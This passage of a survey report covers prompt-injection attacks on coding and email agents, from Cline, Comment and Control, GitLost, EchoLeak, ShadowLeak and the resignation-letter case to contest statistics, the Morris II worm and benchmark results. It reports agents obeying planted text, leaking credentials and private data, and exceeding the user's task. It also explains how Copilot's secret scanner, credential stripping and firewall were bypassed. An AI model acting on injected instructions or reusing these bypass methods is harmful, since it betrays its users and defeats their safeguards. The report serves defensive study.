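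Khan's demonstration and the unauthorised release fit together well, but the evidence for each link between them varies.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An issue title could make the agent run an attacker's code | Khan did it in a copy of the repository |
| An attacker could get from there to the publishing tokens | Khan and Rizwan both describe the route; neither reports a complete test on Cline |
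| Someone tampered with Cline's cache before Khan published | Nightly jobs failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way typical of Khan's own public attack tool |
| The intruder got in through an issue title | Unconfirmed; Khan calls it the most obvious path |
| Someone published version 2.3.0 with the token that Cline had failed to revoke | Cline confirms it |

SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* also notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got the token. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a newsletter article, blames a bug hunter who found Khan's test before Khan published it. That would fit the dates of the failed jobs, but it is one newsletter's account. The case proves that Cline's pipeline was open to prompt injection, and somebody probably broke in that way, though this is unproven.

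Cline has since removed its triage agents and stopped using the cache in jobs that publish. It has replaced the long-lived npm token with a short-lived proof of identity that GitHub issues to the publishing workflow for each release. Before the attack, Cline required a maintainer to approve production releases, but that rule applied only inside the pipeline, and someone with a stolen token can publish from any computer.

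### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan disclosed an attack on agents from three suppliers, which he had tested with two researchers from Johns Hopkins University. He called it "Comment and Control", after "command and control", the usual term for the channel through which an attacker directs hijacked machines. This attack uses GitHub as the channel. The attacker writes an instruction in a title or comment, and the agent steals credentials and posts them where the attacker can read them.

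| Agent | Where the order was | What the agent leaked | Bounty | Supplier's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | Model key and GitHub token, in its review | $100 | Blocked one command and updated its documentation |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Issue title and comments | Model key, in a public comment | $1,337 | Added warnings to the agent's prompt |
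| GitHub's Copilot agent | HTML comment in an issue | Four credentials, in a pull request | $500 | Called it a known limitation and said it was exploring restrictions |

The first two agents start automatically, whereas a maintainer has to assign an issue to Copilot. Copilot also had the most protection. GitHub removed credentials from the agent's shell environment, scanned its code for secrets before the code left the machine, and restricted its network access. Guan's account, reposted as ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), describes how the attack got past all three protections. Other processes on the same machine still held the credentials, and the shell could inspect those processes. The agent encoded the credentials, which kept the scanner from recognising them. It then saved them in a file and pushed it to GitHub, which the firewall has to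 allow because the agent delivers its work that way.

Guan's attack is also hard to reconcile with GitHub's statement that it removes HTML comments before Copilot reads an issue. Either the filter missed his comment or it wasn't working when he ran the test.

The suppliers' fixes are narrow. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Google left the agent's tools as they were, so its fix depends on the model heeding the new warnings. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, but said that it had not designed the action to withstand prompt injection. Guan points out that other commands can read the same data as the one Anthropic blocked, although he didn't attempt a full bypass after the fix. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* criticises all three companies for paying for the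 reports and then keeping quiet about the flaws. (Microsoft owns GitHub.)

SecurityWeek reports no victims, but this is only weak reassurance because an attacker can remove the evidence afterwards. ThreatCluster also carries a press report in which Guan's attacker changes the pull request's title back to something innocent, closes the request and deletes the agent's message.

Guan's attack worked on Claude, but in GitInject every Claude model ignored the attacks in pull request text. The two tests used different Anthropic products, and the one Guan attacked placed no limits on the agent's tools. A research paper also called *Comment and Control* (2026) notes that the attacker's text is only part of the prompt that the workflow assembles. Whether an attack works therefore depends on the workflow's trigger, the rest of the prompt and the tools allowed, as well as the model.

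### A flaw upstream of thousands of projects

Claude Code Action is a packaged step that projects add to their workflows. They usually refer to it by a version label such as "v1", and the runner downloads whatever code the label currently points to. Anyone who could change that code could run their own commands in the pipelines of all these projects. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes how an attacker could have done so by opening one issue.

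By default, the action refuses requests from people without write access to the repository. But its check let through every GitHub App, a program that acts on GitHub under its own name, apparently on the assumption that an administrator must have installed it. In fact, anyone can create an app, and an app can open an issue in any public repository. Only one of the action's two modes also checked that a human had made the request.

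RyotaK's injection imitated an error, as Khan's did. The issue's description looked like a message that the description had failed to load, followed by steps for retrying. Claude followed those steps, read the job's environment variables and wrote them into the issue. The variables included the credentials the job uses to prove its identity to Anthropic's server, which then issues a token that allows changes to the repository's code and workflows. An attacker with the credentials could request the same token.

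Anthropic's repository for the action ran a similar workflow. An attacker could have used this method to alter the action, and the altered version would have run in every project that followed the version label. Projects set to use one exact saved version would have been unaffected, at least until they updated.

RyotaK found a second problem in the example workflow that Anthropic published for sorting issues, which many projects had copied. The workflow accepted issues from anyone. An attacker could get the agent to reveal its token in a public summary of the job, then use the token to edit other people's issues. Once a trusted user mentioned Claude in an issue, the attacker could add instructions to that issue before the agent read it. Khan had found the same gap between approval and reading in Copilot.

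Anthropic fixed the faulty check on 16 January 2026, four days after RyotaK reported it, and dealt with the other problems over the following months. The action now rejects apps by default, ignores text edited after the trigger, no longer publishes the summary by default, and removes credentials from the environment of programs that Claude starts. RyotaK received $4,800. He shows a test commit he made through the flaw but reports no malicious change to the action itself. But he writes that attackers had already exploited variants of the mistake in the copied workflow, and his timeline lists Cline as a case.

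He still advises against letting strangers trigger the action, and says he has reported around 50 ways to get past Claude Code's permission system. In *Claude Code Action Bug*, Amartya and Sood report a later flaw that supports his caution. In version 1.0.185, the check on who had started the job and the filter for late comments relied on different events, so someone who could label issues but not change code could slip text into an authorised job. Anthropic rated the flaw as high severity.

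### GitLost

An attacker doesn't always need a credential, because the agent's ordinary access may be enough. GitHub Agentic Workflows, introduced in 2026, turn a project's plain Markdown description of a task into an automated workflow run by an agent. In July 2026 the security firm Noma disclosed GitLost, an attack on this feature. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, Noma's researchers wrote a polite issue in an organisation's public repository, and the agent responded by copying the contents of a private repository into a public comment.

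The agent had permission to read the private repository and to comment on the public one. Hiding its credentials or making them expire sooner would not have stopped the leak, because the agent never revealed them. The organisation could have prevented the leak by not letting an agent that answers strangers read private code.

Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) describes the workflow as misconfigured, while SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's feature. The wording affects who is expected to act. If the fault lies in the configuration, each organisation has to find and correct its own workflows. According to The Next Web, Noma's researchers say the flaw can't be fixed in code, and GitHub hadn't documented it at the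 time. An organisation that adopted the feature might therefore not have known there was anything to correct.

Noma produced the leak itself as a demonstration. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) adds that the workflow started when the issue was assigned, so opening one would not have been enough. In the closest test in GitInject, an issue asked the agent to list the names of the owner's private repositories. GPT-4o-mini did so in all five runs on Cline's workflow, while three Claude and three Gemini models never did on their makers' workflows. An attack like GitLost may therefore succeed far more often in some set-ups than in others.

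## How an email can take over an email agent

GitLost depended on an organisation letting one agent read strangers' issues, read a private repository and post public comments. An email agent usually has equivalent access as soon as it is set up. Anyone who knows the address can write to the inbox, the inbox holds private messages, and the agent's job includes sending messages, which can leak data.

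An inbox also lacks some of the protections of a code project. GitHub keeps a list of who may change the code, so software can tell a maintainer from a stranger. A mail program has little more than the sender's address, which attackers can sometimes fake. The agent can't just ignore strangers either, because the user may be waiting for a message from one. A coding agent's changes usually wait in a pull request until somebody merges them. An email agent's messages go out without review unless the product adds that step, and the user can't take back a message that someone has already read.

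Colleagues email each other all day asking for things like forwarded files and confirmed dates, so a filter can't treat every instruction as an attack. Emails can also hide text, because a message often contains a formatted version and a plain version, and a mail program normally displays only one. Daniel Rapp of the security firm Proofpoint said in TechRepublic's *Are Your AI Assistants Under Attack?* that the two versions were completely different in some recent attacks.

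### The resignation letter

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on the company's web browser. In the browser's agent mode, the model views pages, clicks and types as the user would, including in accounts where the user is logged in. OpenAI's automated attacker found the attack during testing.

The attacker first placed an email in the user's inbox containing an instruction to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI's illustration shows that such text can sit below the email's signature, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the planted email, treated its instruction as authoritative and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

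This is a clearer failure than most of the coding cases because the user had given the sender no authority, unlike a developer who hands an agent a stranger's issue. The resignation was also not part of the task. OpenAI sensibly advises users to give agents specific tasks instead of telling them to review their email and do whatever is needed. The user in this example had given a specific task, and OpenAI acknowledges that narrow requests make attacks harder but don't eliminate the risk.

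The automated attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for successful attacks. It writes a candidate injection, tries it on a simulated copy of the agent, reads the agent's reasoning and actions, then revises the text and tries again. OpenAI doesn't show that reasoning to outsiders, so a criminal would have less information to work with. The company gives no success rate for the attack.

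OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent on similar attacks and released it to all Atlas users. When the demonstration was repeated, the updated agent detected the planted email and flagged it to the user, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*. A spokesperson declined to say whether the update had produced a measurable improvement. An agent trained to recognise some kinds of attack may still miss a new kind, and OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve the problem.

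Atlas is also supposed to ask for confirmation before it sends an email. OpenAI doesn't mention a confirmation request in its account of the demonstration. If one had appeared, most people would presumably have noticed that they were about to resign, but they would be less likely to notice a wrong recipient or an extra attachment on an email they had asked Atlas to send.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, a separate product from GitHub's coding agent, answers employees' questions using their mail and files. It searches these for relevant passages and adds them to the model's context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could exploit this search by sending one email.

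*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack of that name from Aim's disclosure. The attacker sends an employee a message that reads like ordinary business correspondence but contains instructions meant for Copilot. The attack works even if the employee ignores the message. When the employee later asks Copilot about an internal matter, the search retrieves the attacker's email along with the company's own documents. Copilot follows the instructions and adds an image to its answer, with confidential details written into the image's web address. The chat window automatically tries to load the image, which sends the address, and the details in it, to the attacker's server.

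The attack had to get past three Microsoft safeguards. A classifier looked for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from answers, and the chat window loaded images only from approved sites. Aim bypassed all three, the last by sending the request through a Microsoft service that was already approved. The email also contained an instruction not to mention the email in the answer, so the employee would have noticed at most a broken image.

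*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024. An attack using it also started with an email and a search of the inbox, but the data left only if the user clicked a link. EchoLeak is called a "zero-click" attack because it didn't need that click, though it still needed the employee to use Copilot and the search to retrieve the attacker's email.

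The research team at Aim named the technique "LLM Scope Violation". In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) expects the term to apply to other assistants too. The technique is close to Hardy's confused deputy, since Copilot used the employee's access for someone who had none. Willison, in a blog post of the same title commenting on Aim's article, calls the attack an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. He uses "lethal trifecta" for any system that combines private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out.

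Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no customers attacked this way. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of "weaponizing" prompt injection to take data from a production system. "Weaponizing" is a strong word here, since researchers found the flaw and reported it privately, but Aim did show that the attack worked on a product thousands of companies were using.

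### Leaking an answer and taking an action

Reddy and Gujral point out that Copilot couldn't send email on its own. It only wrote an answer, and the chat window sent the data out when it displayed that answer. A company that thought it was safe because Copilot couldn't send anything would have been wrong. The Atlas agent, by contrast, used an ability that the user had knowingly given it.

ShadowLeak was an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which can search a connected Gmail account and browse the web to prepare a report. The attacker's email contained hidden instructions to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address that included the data. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the visit came from OpenAI's servers, so the monitoring systems of the user's company might have had no record of it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early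 August.

| Case | What the user did | What the model did | How the data or message left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot flaw fixed in 2024 | Clicked a link | Searched the inbox and put what it found in the link | Through the click |
| EchoLeak | Asked an unrelated question | Put confidential details in an image's address | The chat window loaded the image |
| ShadowLeak | Used Deep Research with Gmail connected | Searched the inbox and visited an address containing the data | From OpenAI's servers |
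| Resignation letter | Asked for an out-of-office reply | Wrote and sent an email | From the user's own account |

As a fix, a supplier can stop a chat window from loading outside images and lose very little, because few people need pictures from strangers' websites in an answer about their work. But an email agent that can't send email loses much of its usefulness, so any fix there has to limit which messages the agent may send after reading a stranger's text.

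An attacker can also use an agent's browser to send data out. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes an email whose subject line led Google's Gemini assistant to open a browser at an address containing the subject of another message. Whoever owns the website can read that subject in the requested address, so permission to open web pages can leak email just as permission to send mail can.

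### Microsoft's contest

Microsoft and its partners organised a public contest that gives an idea of how hard these attacks are to write, which the demonstrations do not. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. In two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions against a simulated email assistant.

Each participant wrote an email. A simulated user then asked the assistant for a summary or the answer to a question, and the attack succeeded if the assistant sent a particular message to a particular address. In the first two levels, the model always read the attacker's email, along with one other email in level 1 and nine in level 2. In levels 3 and 4, the model read it only if a search selected it. Level 4 also required the attacker to extract a profit forecast from another email. The models were Microsoft's Phi-3-medium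 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

The organisers tried four defences separately and then all of them together. Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can recognise it. Prompt Shield, a Microsoft product, classifies text as an injection or not. A third defence uses a language model to judge the email, and TaskTracker checks a model's internal activity for signs that the email has changed its task. Participants knew how the defences worked and learned which stage each submission had reached, so they could adapt their attacks.

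The first phase received about 371,000 submissions, and the model read about 362,000 of them. The organisers recorded the model's actions even when a detector had flagged the email.

| Stage in phase 1 | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The model read the email | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| It called the sending tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| The address was right | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| The content was right too | 3,000 | 21,400 |

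Only the 3,000 submissions in the bottom left count as full successes, or 0.8% of the total. The detectors flagged 88% of the emails that would otherwise have worked. That share would be slightly higher without the levels that used only spotlighting, which flags nothing. Flagged emails got the model to call the tool 19% of the time, compared with 4% for unflagged ones. Softening an email's wording to get past a detector apparently also makes the model less likely to follow it.

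The share of teams that eventually succeeded is a better measure of the danger to a real inbox than the 0.8%, because participants faced no penalty for failures and submitted many emails to see what would happen. On level 4 with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that tried got past the text classifier, 32% got past the model acting as judge, and 17% beat all the defences together. Across the levels, successful teams needed an average of 89 submissions before they first beat the classifier and 506 before they first beat the judge, though the numbers varied enormously between teams.

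A criminal can practise on their own account and send the victim only the version that works, avoiding the attention that 506 strange emails to one person would probably attract. While practising, the criminal could also read the assistant's replies, which the contest hid from participants.

In the second phase the organisers strengthened the defences, and nobody beat GPT-4o-mini with all of them active. They changed several things at once, so it's unclear which change helped. The defences can also flag legitimate email. When Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the contest's detectors on 1,000 real emails from the energy company Enron, 10% set off at least one detector, which they consider too many for a real product. The text classifier raised no false alarms on that sample, but it caught only 60% to 68% of the first-phase attacks that had triggered the tool.

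One successful attack email reads like a note from a stressed colleague who needs a confirmation sent and offers pizza and beer in return. A classifier that blocked it would also have to block a good deal of ordinary office mail. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that a defence should check whether the sender is addressing the user or the assistant, and whether the user asked for the proposed action.

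Both models are old now. The researchers also replayed attacks from the contest on other models without tailoring them. Of these attacks, 58% made GPT-4o call the tool, 47% worked on GPT-5 mini, and 22.8% worked on GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting. They also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks from a list of the contestants' techniques, and 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2. Even 10 successes matter, because an attacker needs only one and these attacks were first drafts.

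### Messages that copy themselves

A hijacked email agent can also write to other people's agents. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) used email text to build a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. They named it Morris II, after the worm that spread across the early internet in 1988.

It relies on a prompt that makes the model reproduce the prompt. If $G$ is the model, $x$ the attacker's text, $w$ and $y$ whatever surrounds it in the context, and $\Vert$ joins pieces of text, the attacker wants

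$$G(w \Vert x \Vert y) \rightarrow \text{payload} \Vert x.$$

Here "payload" has its older meaning in computer security, the harmful part of the worm's output, such as private data or spam. The output also contains $x$, so it passes the attack on to anyone who receives it.

In one version of the worm, an assistant stores the infected email in the database it searches when drafting replies. When a later message arrives and the search retrieves the infected email, the assistant writes a reply containing personal data and a copy of the malicious prompt. The recipient's assistant then stores that reply. In a second version, the prompt is in an attached image, and the model's output makes the mail program forward the message immediately. Cohen and colleagues tested the worm with Gemini Pro, GPT-4 and LLaVA, an openly available model that reads images.

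The researchers ran all of this on virtual machines, using their own real emails and an email program they had written. The peer-reviewed version, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen et al., 2025), reports that each infected client compromised 20 others within one to three days on a test network where the other clients also ran assistants. A real worm would need many of its victims' correspondents to have assistants that store incoming mail and reply in much the same way. *AgentWorm* (2026) adds that this kind of attack stops once the search no longer retrieves the infected message.

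Researchers have since built worms that persist longer. *AgentWorm* reports a 63% success rate among agents running OpenClaw, and *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes spread across three agent frameworks in isolated test systems. But *Compositional Threat Analysis* (August 2026) still treats Morris II as evidence that an email worm is feasible, not as an attack observed on public email systems. The Miasma worm reached real projects, but it spread through code repositories.

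### What attackers have actually sent

On 7 October 2026, the email security company Barracuda reported a phishing campaign aimed at both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the sample email, which looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient. It carried a password-protected attachment for the recipient to open, which would lead to stolen credentials or malware. It also contained hidden text that could make the assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent when summarizing the inbox.

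This attack works even if the assistant can't send anything, because it only has to write a misleading summary that leads the person to open the attachment. People who have learned to distrust urgent emails may still trust an urgent line in their assistant's summary. Barracuda also describes an invoice email with a hidden instruction to add a false task to the summary, telling the reader to change a supplier's bank details.

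The report is good evidence that someone has written and sent such emails, but Barracuda doesn't say how many. It describes only what an assistant "could" do with the hidden text. Mascellino's account includes no case in which an assistant obeyed or a company lost money as a result, and it doesn't identify an assistant that Barracuda tested the emails on.

Earlier reports are similar. In 2025 Barracuda said it had found malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails. Its example of the danger, according to IDM's *Threat Spotlight*, was a Copilot flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. In *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection*, Apostol (2025) reported possible hidden prompts in an August 2025 Gmail phishing campaign, apparently meant for automated security tools.

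Larger counts cover a different use of hidden text. Barracuda found over a million phishing emails containing hidden text, according to LineaEDP's *Phishing*, but the text was harmless filler meant to make security filters classify the message as safe. Sublime Security, another email security company, described the same trick in May 2026, including one example that used an entire romance novel as filler. One of its engineers, who also saw a few dozen unique cases in one week, said in IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks*, "We did not see it work."

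When a search for invisible characters in email suddenly produced many more hits, Microsoft expected to find hidden instructions to AI assistants. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns* reports that the company found none in the messages it sampled. The senders had put the characters inside words such as "funding" so that keyword filters wouldn't recognise them. Counting every email with hidden text as an attack on an assistant would therefore greatly overestimate the number of attempts.

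The number of successful attacks is harder to estimate, because victims may not notice anything to report. An employee hit by EchoLeak would have seen a broken image, and someone who opened a malicious attachment would probably blame the email without thinking about the summary in which the assistant recommended opening it. The assistants' suppliers can find out more easily, since their systems handle both the incoming message and the assistant's output.

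## How often attacks are tried and how often they work

Email security companies can count messages with hidden text, but they have published little about how many of those messages target an AI assistant. Attempts are easier to measure on GitHub, because anyone can collect its public issues and pull requests.

Published rates for prompt injection range from one in several million to more than nine in ten, largely because they measure different things. Some measure how common attempts are, some how often a single attempt succeeds, and some how often an attacker succeeds over repeated attempts. Even if attacks are very rare on GitHub, a well-written one can still work most of the time.

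### A year of hidden text on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo scanned 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments. These included every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026, about 95 million in total. The rest came from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, and went back to August 2025.

Their program extracted HTML comments and discarded markers known to come from ordinary software, which left 4.9 million items with hidden text. Two language models then searched these in turn for text aimed at an AI agent and kept 13,141 items. In 60% of those, the hidden text came entirely from the project's own templates. GitHub copies a project's template into each new issue, so a note in the template looks as though the person filing the issue hid it. The researchers removed these cases by checking each project's template history, then reviewed the remaining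 5,251 items by hand. They confirmed 2,281 findings, or 16 per million items.

| Use of the hidden text | Findings | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects directing their own agents | 1,519 | 67% | An agent claims an issue so that other agents leave it alone |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | 16% | A request that Copilot write its review in Japanese |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 | 15% | A notice that agents must not fill in the part of a form meant for humans |
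| Attacks | 43 | 2% | A false note that a triage agent should let an issue through |

Nakibly and Babo define an attack as text intended to make another party's agent act against that party. The 43 attacks amount to one in 3.3 million items. Four more turned up in the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories, but these were two texts that each appeared in two copies of a project. One told agents to buy a token, and the other told any coding agent to carry out a long download and training sequence without asking the user for confirmation.

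Of the 43 attacks, 19 were meant to steal credentials or other secrets, and 8 were meant to forge an agent's verdict, for instance by claiming that somebody had already reviewed the issue. The other 16 were meant to make the agent do an unrelated task. Eleven of those came from one account, which filed the same bait issue in eleven of its own repositories, so the number of separate efforts was well below 43. The issue required agents to star all the account's repositories, follow the account and copy the project before starting the work.

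Attackers chose their targets with some care. In 24 cases they addressed a kind of agent that the project ran, usually one that sorts issues, and in nine they named its real tools or output fields. Nineteen attacks were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Google's gemini-cli received four of the attacks in under six months, while almost every other project on GitHub received none, so the average of one in 3.3 million is a poor guide to any one project's risk.

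Some of the attackers were probably security researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that a payload ran, and several targeted companies that pay for reported flaws. Nakibly and Babo still count these as attacks because such services can receive real secrets. Among the attackers' accounts that still existed, the median age at the time of the attack was 2.8 years, so few attackers had opened an account for the purpose.

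### Why most suspected attacks were something else

The second language model labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks. The manual review confirmed 32 of them and found 11 more attacks among items the model had labelled as attempts to steer an agent's writing. Of the items wrongly labelled as attacks, 830 were not findings and 101 were projects' instructions to their own agents.

The classifier's task was almost impossible, because the same words can be an attack or a legitimate setting depending on who wrote them and whose agent reads them. A project may tell its triage agent to skip an issue, but an outsider who writes the same sentence is attacking it. One project's own automated workflow posts a comment ordering its AI reviewer to execute a command without question, which sounds more like an attack than many real attacks do. The classifier saw only the title, the hidden text and the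 repository's name. The human reviewers could also check the visible part of the issue, the project's code and the author's history.

Attacks are also so rare that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than there are attacks. Excluding template text, the model wrongly flagged about one in every 5,000 items with hidden text as an attack, which produced 987 false alarms for 32 real attacks. Searching for suspicious phrases did about as badly. In one month of GitHub text, 116 of 123 matches were false alarms, including 29 vulnerability reports and security discussions that quoted attacks.

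### Projects that talk to their own agents

The largest category, which Nakibly and Babo had not expected, consists of hidden comments left for a project's own agents. They appear in 178 projects, and most are messages from one agent to another. In one project, an agent that wants to work on an issue posts a hidden claim, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread, and whichever agent posted the earliest claim takes the issue. In other projects, a maintainer or an automated workflow leaves instructions for an AI reviewer.

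Between June and September 2026, the practice grew from 1.9 to 10.1 findings per million new issues and pull requests, and the number of projects in the data using it rose from 11 to 69. Attacks showed no clear trend over the same months.

This growth could help attackers, because anyone who can comment on an issue can type the same markers. In ten projects, the researchers found 47 markers that record an approval, a change's readiness to merge or a skipped check. If a project's software doesn't check who posted a marker, an outsider could approve their own change. Nakibly and Babo did not examine whether the software checks this, and none of the attacks they found copied a marker that a project used.

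### What the census misses

The census covers only hidden text, and in issues, pull requests and comments, only HTML comments. It would have missed several of the best-known demonstrations, including those that used picture markup (Trail of Bits), visible titles (Khan's attack on Cline and Guan's on Anthropic's code reviewer) and false error reports (Tenet).

The search also did not cover instruction files, source code, commit messages or private repositories. Its coverage of comments was sparse, since GH Archive held only about 2% of the issues that the researchers' own collection recorded in August 2026. An attacker who restored the original text within seconds, as Khan did with Copilot, would probably have left nothing to collect.

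The census may also be missing attacks that caused the screening model to report nothing, and the number of these is hard to estimate. The first language model to screen the text was GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast OpenAI model that later followed some of the attacks when it was tested as the targeted agent. The researchers marked the text as data and told the screening model never to follow it, which probably helped.

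Nakibly and Babo therefore treat their counts as lower bounds. They know of no earlier measurement of prompt injection on a code-hosting site, so the number of attacks in visible text is unknown.

### Replaying the attacks

Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks to five current models. Luna carried out eight of them (19%), one of those only partially. GPT-5.6 Terra and three Claude 5.5 models carried out none. Luna also carried out none after the researchers removed the HTML comments.

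The 19% is an average over different kinds of attack. The eleven bait issues all failed, and counting them as a single text would raise the rate to 8 in 33, or 24%. Luna obeyed 7 of the 17 attacks aimed at agents that sort issues. It also obeyed attacks meant to forge a verdict (4 of 8) more often than attacks meant to steal secrets (4 of 19), perhaps because applying a label is a normal part of the job. Projects that run an agent on every new issue have a reason to choose a small, cheap model, so the weakest result came from a type of model they are likely to use.

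The zeros for the other models include many runs in which the agent did no work. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16. An attacker who only wanted to stop a triage agent from working would have succeeded in those runs. The agents still refused in some cases after the researchers removed the hidden text, so the visible part of the issue may have triggered those refusals.

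The replay may understate the danger because it used simulated tools, and simulators can miss attacks that work in live pipelines. Even if the simulation were accurate, zero successes in 43 attempts would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 8%.

### Requests that look like part of the job

Rates are much higher in designed tests. In *IssueTrojanBench*, Singh, Yang and Chen (2026) tested three coding agents, Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop, with malicious issues. They produced 696 malicious variants of six genuine issues from two Python projects and ran each variant on six combinations of agent and model, for a total of 4,176 runs. With their ordinary safeguards in place, the agents took the unsafe action in 66.5% of runs.

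Success depended heavily on what the issue asked for, according to figures in *IssueTrojanBench and the Malicious Issue Attack Surface* (2026).

| Requested action | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Install a malicious package | 96.6% |
| Change the agent's settings to turn off safety prompts | 84.7% |
| Create hidden scripts disguised as test checks | 59.8% |
| Start thousands of worker threads | 24.9% |

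Installing a package is a routine step in fixing a bug, so an agent has little reason to object unless it checks the package. But starting 10,000 threads looks odd in almost any task.

The researchers also moved the malicious text around in the issue, translated it into Mandarin, hid it in HTML comments and set it in tiny type. None of these changes made much difference. The delivery route didn't matter much either, except when the text was in an image's description. Those attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time, compared with 72.2% for text in a PDF, on a website, in a code comment, in an issue or in a reply to an issue.

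The model mattered far more than the product around it in results from Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog. Cursor and Codex Desktop both had an attack success rate of 84.8% with GPT-5.3 Codex, and Cursor and Claude Code both had a rate of 41.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Liu and colleagues had found a large gap between editors running the same model, perhaps because they put their payloads in rule files, which each editor may present to the model differently.

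The exact agreement between products is somewhat suspicious, because separate runs of a language model usually vary and chance alone should have moved these rates by a point or two. The identical 72.2% rate across five delivery routes is suspicious for the same reason. Most likely, the outcome depended almost entirely on the seed issue, the requested action and the model, so many of the 696 variants were in effect repeats of one another. Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents* also stresses that the benchmark uses only six seed issues and one wording of the developer's request. The 66.5% figure is therefore only a rough estimate for issues in general, though it is precise for those six.

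### How the user's request changes the risk

A month later, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, kept the attacks fixed and varied what the user asked for. They planted malicious code in either a setup file or a test file in 20 real repositories. When run, the code sent a secret to an outside server. This is a looser kind of hijacking than most, because the code works on whoever runs the file and doesn't need a model to obey an instruction.

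In the main experiment, Codex with GPT-5.4 carried out four kinds of task. The researchers combined each task with four ways of wording the request and three sets of extra guidance, and used two versions of the attack in every repository, for a total of 1,920 runs. The agent could do anything without asking for approval.

| Task | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
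| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

The riskiest task was about five times as dangerous as the safest. (Zhu and colleagues write 4.5 times, but their figures give 5.3.) In a further breakdown of two tasks, the agent warned the user in 8.2% of runs when told to run the tests and 30.9% when told to install the project. It read the poisoned file in most runs of both tasks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent inspects configuration files when setting up a project but treats test files as something to execute when running tests.

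The wording of the request had a much smaller effect. The researchers collected real requests from social media, grouped them into 15 styles and chose three that had behaved differently in a trial run. The attack succeeded 24.2% of the time with a normal request, 26.2% with a vague request full of typing errors, and 19.4% with a very short, indirect one. Only the drop for the short, indirect request was statistically significant, and only just. The true effect may be even smaller, because the researchers chose these styles for standing out in the trial.

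The paper gives two conflicting explanations for the benefit of short requests. One passage says the agent has so little to go on that it explores the project more thoroughly and discovers the poisoned files. Another says the agent does less work and never reaches them. The evidence favours the second explanation. In the paper's example, the agent made 37 tool calls after the short request, compared with 52 after the normal one, and stopped before running the poisoned tests. Short requests also did not lead to more warnings, as would be expected if the agent were discovering the files more often. A developer could therefore lower the risk by writing worse instructions, but mainly because the agent would test less of its own work.

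The researchers also gave the agent explicit security rules. It raised more alarms, but the attacks did not clearly become less successful, often because the alarm came after the malicious code had run. Running the tests was again the riskiest task on OpenCode, an open-source agent, and on Claude Code. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 resisted the attacks best overall, as it had in the experiments by Singh and colleagues.

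### Public competitions

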